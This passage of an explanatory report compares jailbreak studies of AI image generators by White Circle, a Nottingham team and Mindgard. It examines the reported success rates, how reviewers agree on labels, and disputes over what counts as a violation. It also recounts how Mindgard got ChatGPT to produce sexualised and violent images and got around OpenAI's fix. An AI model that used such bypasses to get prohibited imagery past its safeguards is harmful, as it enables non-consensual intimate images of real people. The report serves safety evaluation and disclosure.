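These rates are many times higher than those White Circle reported for GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, although the attack took much less effort. But several errors and omissions in the paper make the exact figures hard to trust.

Four of the 20 success rates can't come from 150 attempts. Grok's 73.67%, for example, would require 110.5 successes. All four are possible with 300 attempts, so the team may have counted more pictures or verdicts than the paper describes. Some averages in a separate test on Stable Diffusion are also wrong. One style scored 57.58%, 43.38% and 35.62% under three automatic checkers. The average is 45.5%, but the paper gives 35.54%.

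The highest rate in the paper's summary, 74.47%, also comes from the Stable Diffusion test, under a single checker. That test used an open-weight model from 2022, not one of the four services in the table. The researchers don't give exact versions for those services. They also don't report how often plain requests to them succeeded, so readers can't tell how much the special wording helped.

The larger problem is that Mustafa and colleagues did not define "restricted or unsafe content" for each subject. They relied on automatic checkers and their own inspection, which they acknowledge may not match the services' policies or other people's judgement.

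The published examples vary greatly in seriousness. One puts a named person's likeness on a nude figure, which could humiliate that person. Others show statues of women. Another shows a man with a knife beside a frightened woman, which would be ordinary in a crime drama. A service might block the first and deliberately allow the others. In that case, a request that produces a statue is not a jailbreak, because no safeguard has failed.

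### Why the two sets of rates differ

Suppose 100 prompts produce 4 explicit pictures, 56 pictures of statues or mildly suggestive scenes, and 40 refusals. A tester would report a 4% success rate if they counted only the explicit pictures, but 60% if they counted every picture that looks improper.

White Circle's results show part of this effect. On DALL-E 3, the automated judge counted 24.44% of prompts as successes in the second stage, and people confirmed 13.33%. White Circle's judge was already stricter than most. Q16, one of the checkers that the Nottingham team used on Stable Diffusion, had a precision of only 27% when White Circle compared it with human labels for nudity. That comparison is a little unfair, because Q16 detects inappropriate content in general and may have flagged some pictures for reasons other than nudity.

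The number of tries explains very little. If White Circle had generated four pictures per prompt instead of three, DALL-E 3's rate would have risen only to about 17%, assuming the tries were independent.

The two teams also tested different systems. Both included models from OpenAI and Google, but White Circle tested OpenAI's DALL-E and GPT-Image models, while the Nottingham team tested Sora. The Nottingham paper is unclear about whether the Google model it calls "Gemini" was Nano Banana 2 or an older generator.

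Rates can be high even under a strict definition. White Circle's program got confirmed nudity from Leonardo.ai for 40.1% of prompts, and self-injury from Nano Banana 2 for an estimated 47.0%. The Nottingham rates may therefore include many real violations, especially in subjects other than nudity. The Nottingham prompts could also be more effective than a program's, because people chose them.

White Circle's study is good evidence that someone with an automated search can get explicit pictures from well-guarded services, although most attempts fail. The Nottingham study suggests that a larger group, users without any tools, can often get pictures that the researchers considered unsafe, but it doesn't establish how many of those pictures the services meant to block. To separate the effects of the prompts from those of the definitions, someone would have to send both sets of prompts to the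 same model and label all the pictures by the same rules.

Neither set of rates measures how often ordinary users see prohibited pictures. Both teams were trying to get them.

### Disputes over what counts as a violation

Even people who apply the same written rules disagree about pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often several people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

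κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If people agree on 80% of pictures and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The White Circle team's κ was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, its clearest subject. On DALL-E 3's pictures, it was 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate. Whether a picture counted as violent could depend on whether a red liquid looked like blood.

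Developers also change their minds about what to block. According to JCNET's *Além de Grok, ChatGPT também tira roupa de pessoas sem permissão* (2026), OpenAI told a Brazilian newspaper in January 2026 that it had recently corrected "excessively restrictive" systems, which had blocked pictures of breastfeeding and of adults in swimwear in non-sexual settings. On Google's developer forum, a user complained in *Nano Banana Pro* that the filter had begun to block entire categories of clothing, and that this made the tool useless for fashion photography.

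A rule that suits a fashion business can leave other people unprotected. The Brazilian reporter asked ChatGPT to edit photographs of himself and of AI-generated characters, and it replaced their clothes with swimwear. OpenAI said it had protections against using people's images without consent, but did not comment on the examples. Clarice Tavares, research director at the Brazilian organisation InternetLab, told the newspaper that such pictures can count as intimate images under Brazilian law even without full nudity. She cited a 2020 ruling against a man who shared photographs of his former girlfriend in swimwear.

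This kind of edit is a violation when the person pictured hasn't agreed to it. An output filter can detect swimwear, but it can't determine from the picture whether the person agreed, and the user may be the only one involved who knows. A company can either refuse all such edits of real people, as xAI said it would after the Grok scandal, or accept that some abusive ones will get through. A test that counts only nudity, like White Circle's main one, would miss these abusive edits.

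### Mindgard's findings on ChatGPT

White Circle tested image models through developer APIs, while Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tested ChatGPT itself. According to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, the BBC reported in June 2026 that Mindgard had got ChatGPT to produce bloody and sexualised pictures with a prompt that mentioned neither gore nor sex. One picture showed a frightened-looking woman bound and gagged, and others showed nudity. All the people in them were AI-generated adults. The BBC saw some of the pictures and did not publish the prompt.

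The prompt named no forbidden subject, so stopping these pictures was left to the later checks, which failed. Mindgard's finding shows that prohibited pictures could get through all the checks in the product the public uses. Mindgard published no success rate through the BBC, so it is unclear whether this happened on most attempts or only a few.

Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the change. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it combines automated systems with human review to find and block harmful material. The researchers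 said further small changes to the prompt still produced worrying pictures.

*OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), by Mindgard, records that Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January about a way to make sexualised pictures of real and fictional people, and published the finding on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. In June the researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made by another method.
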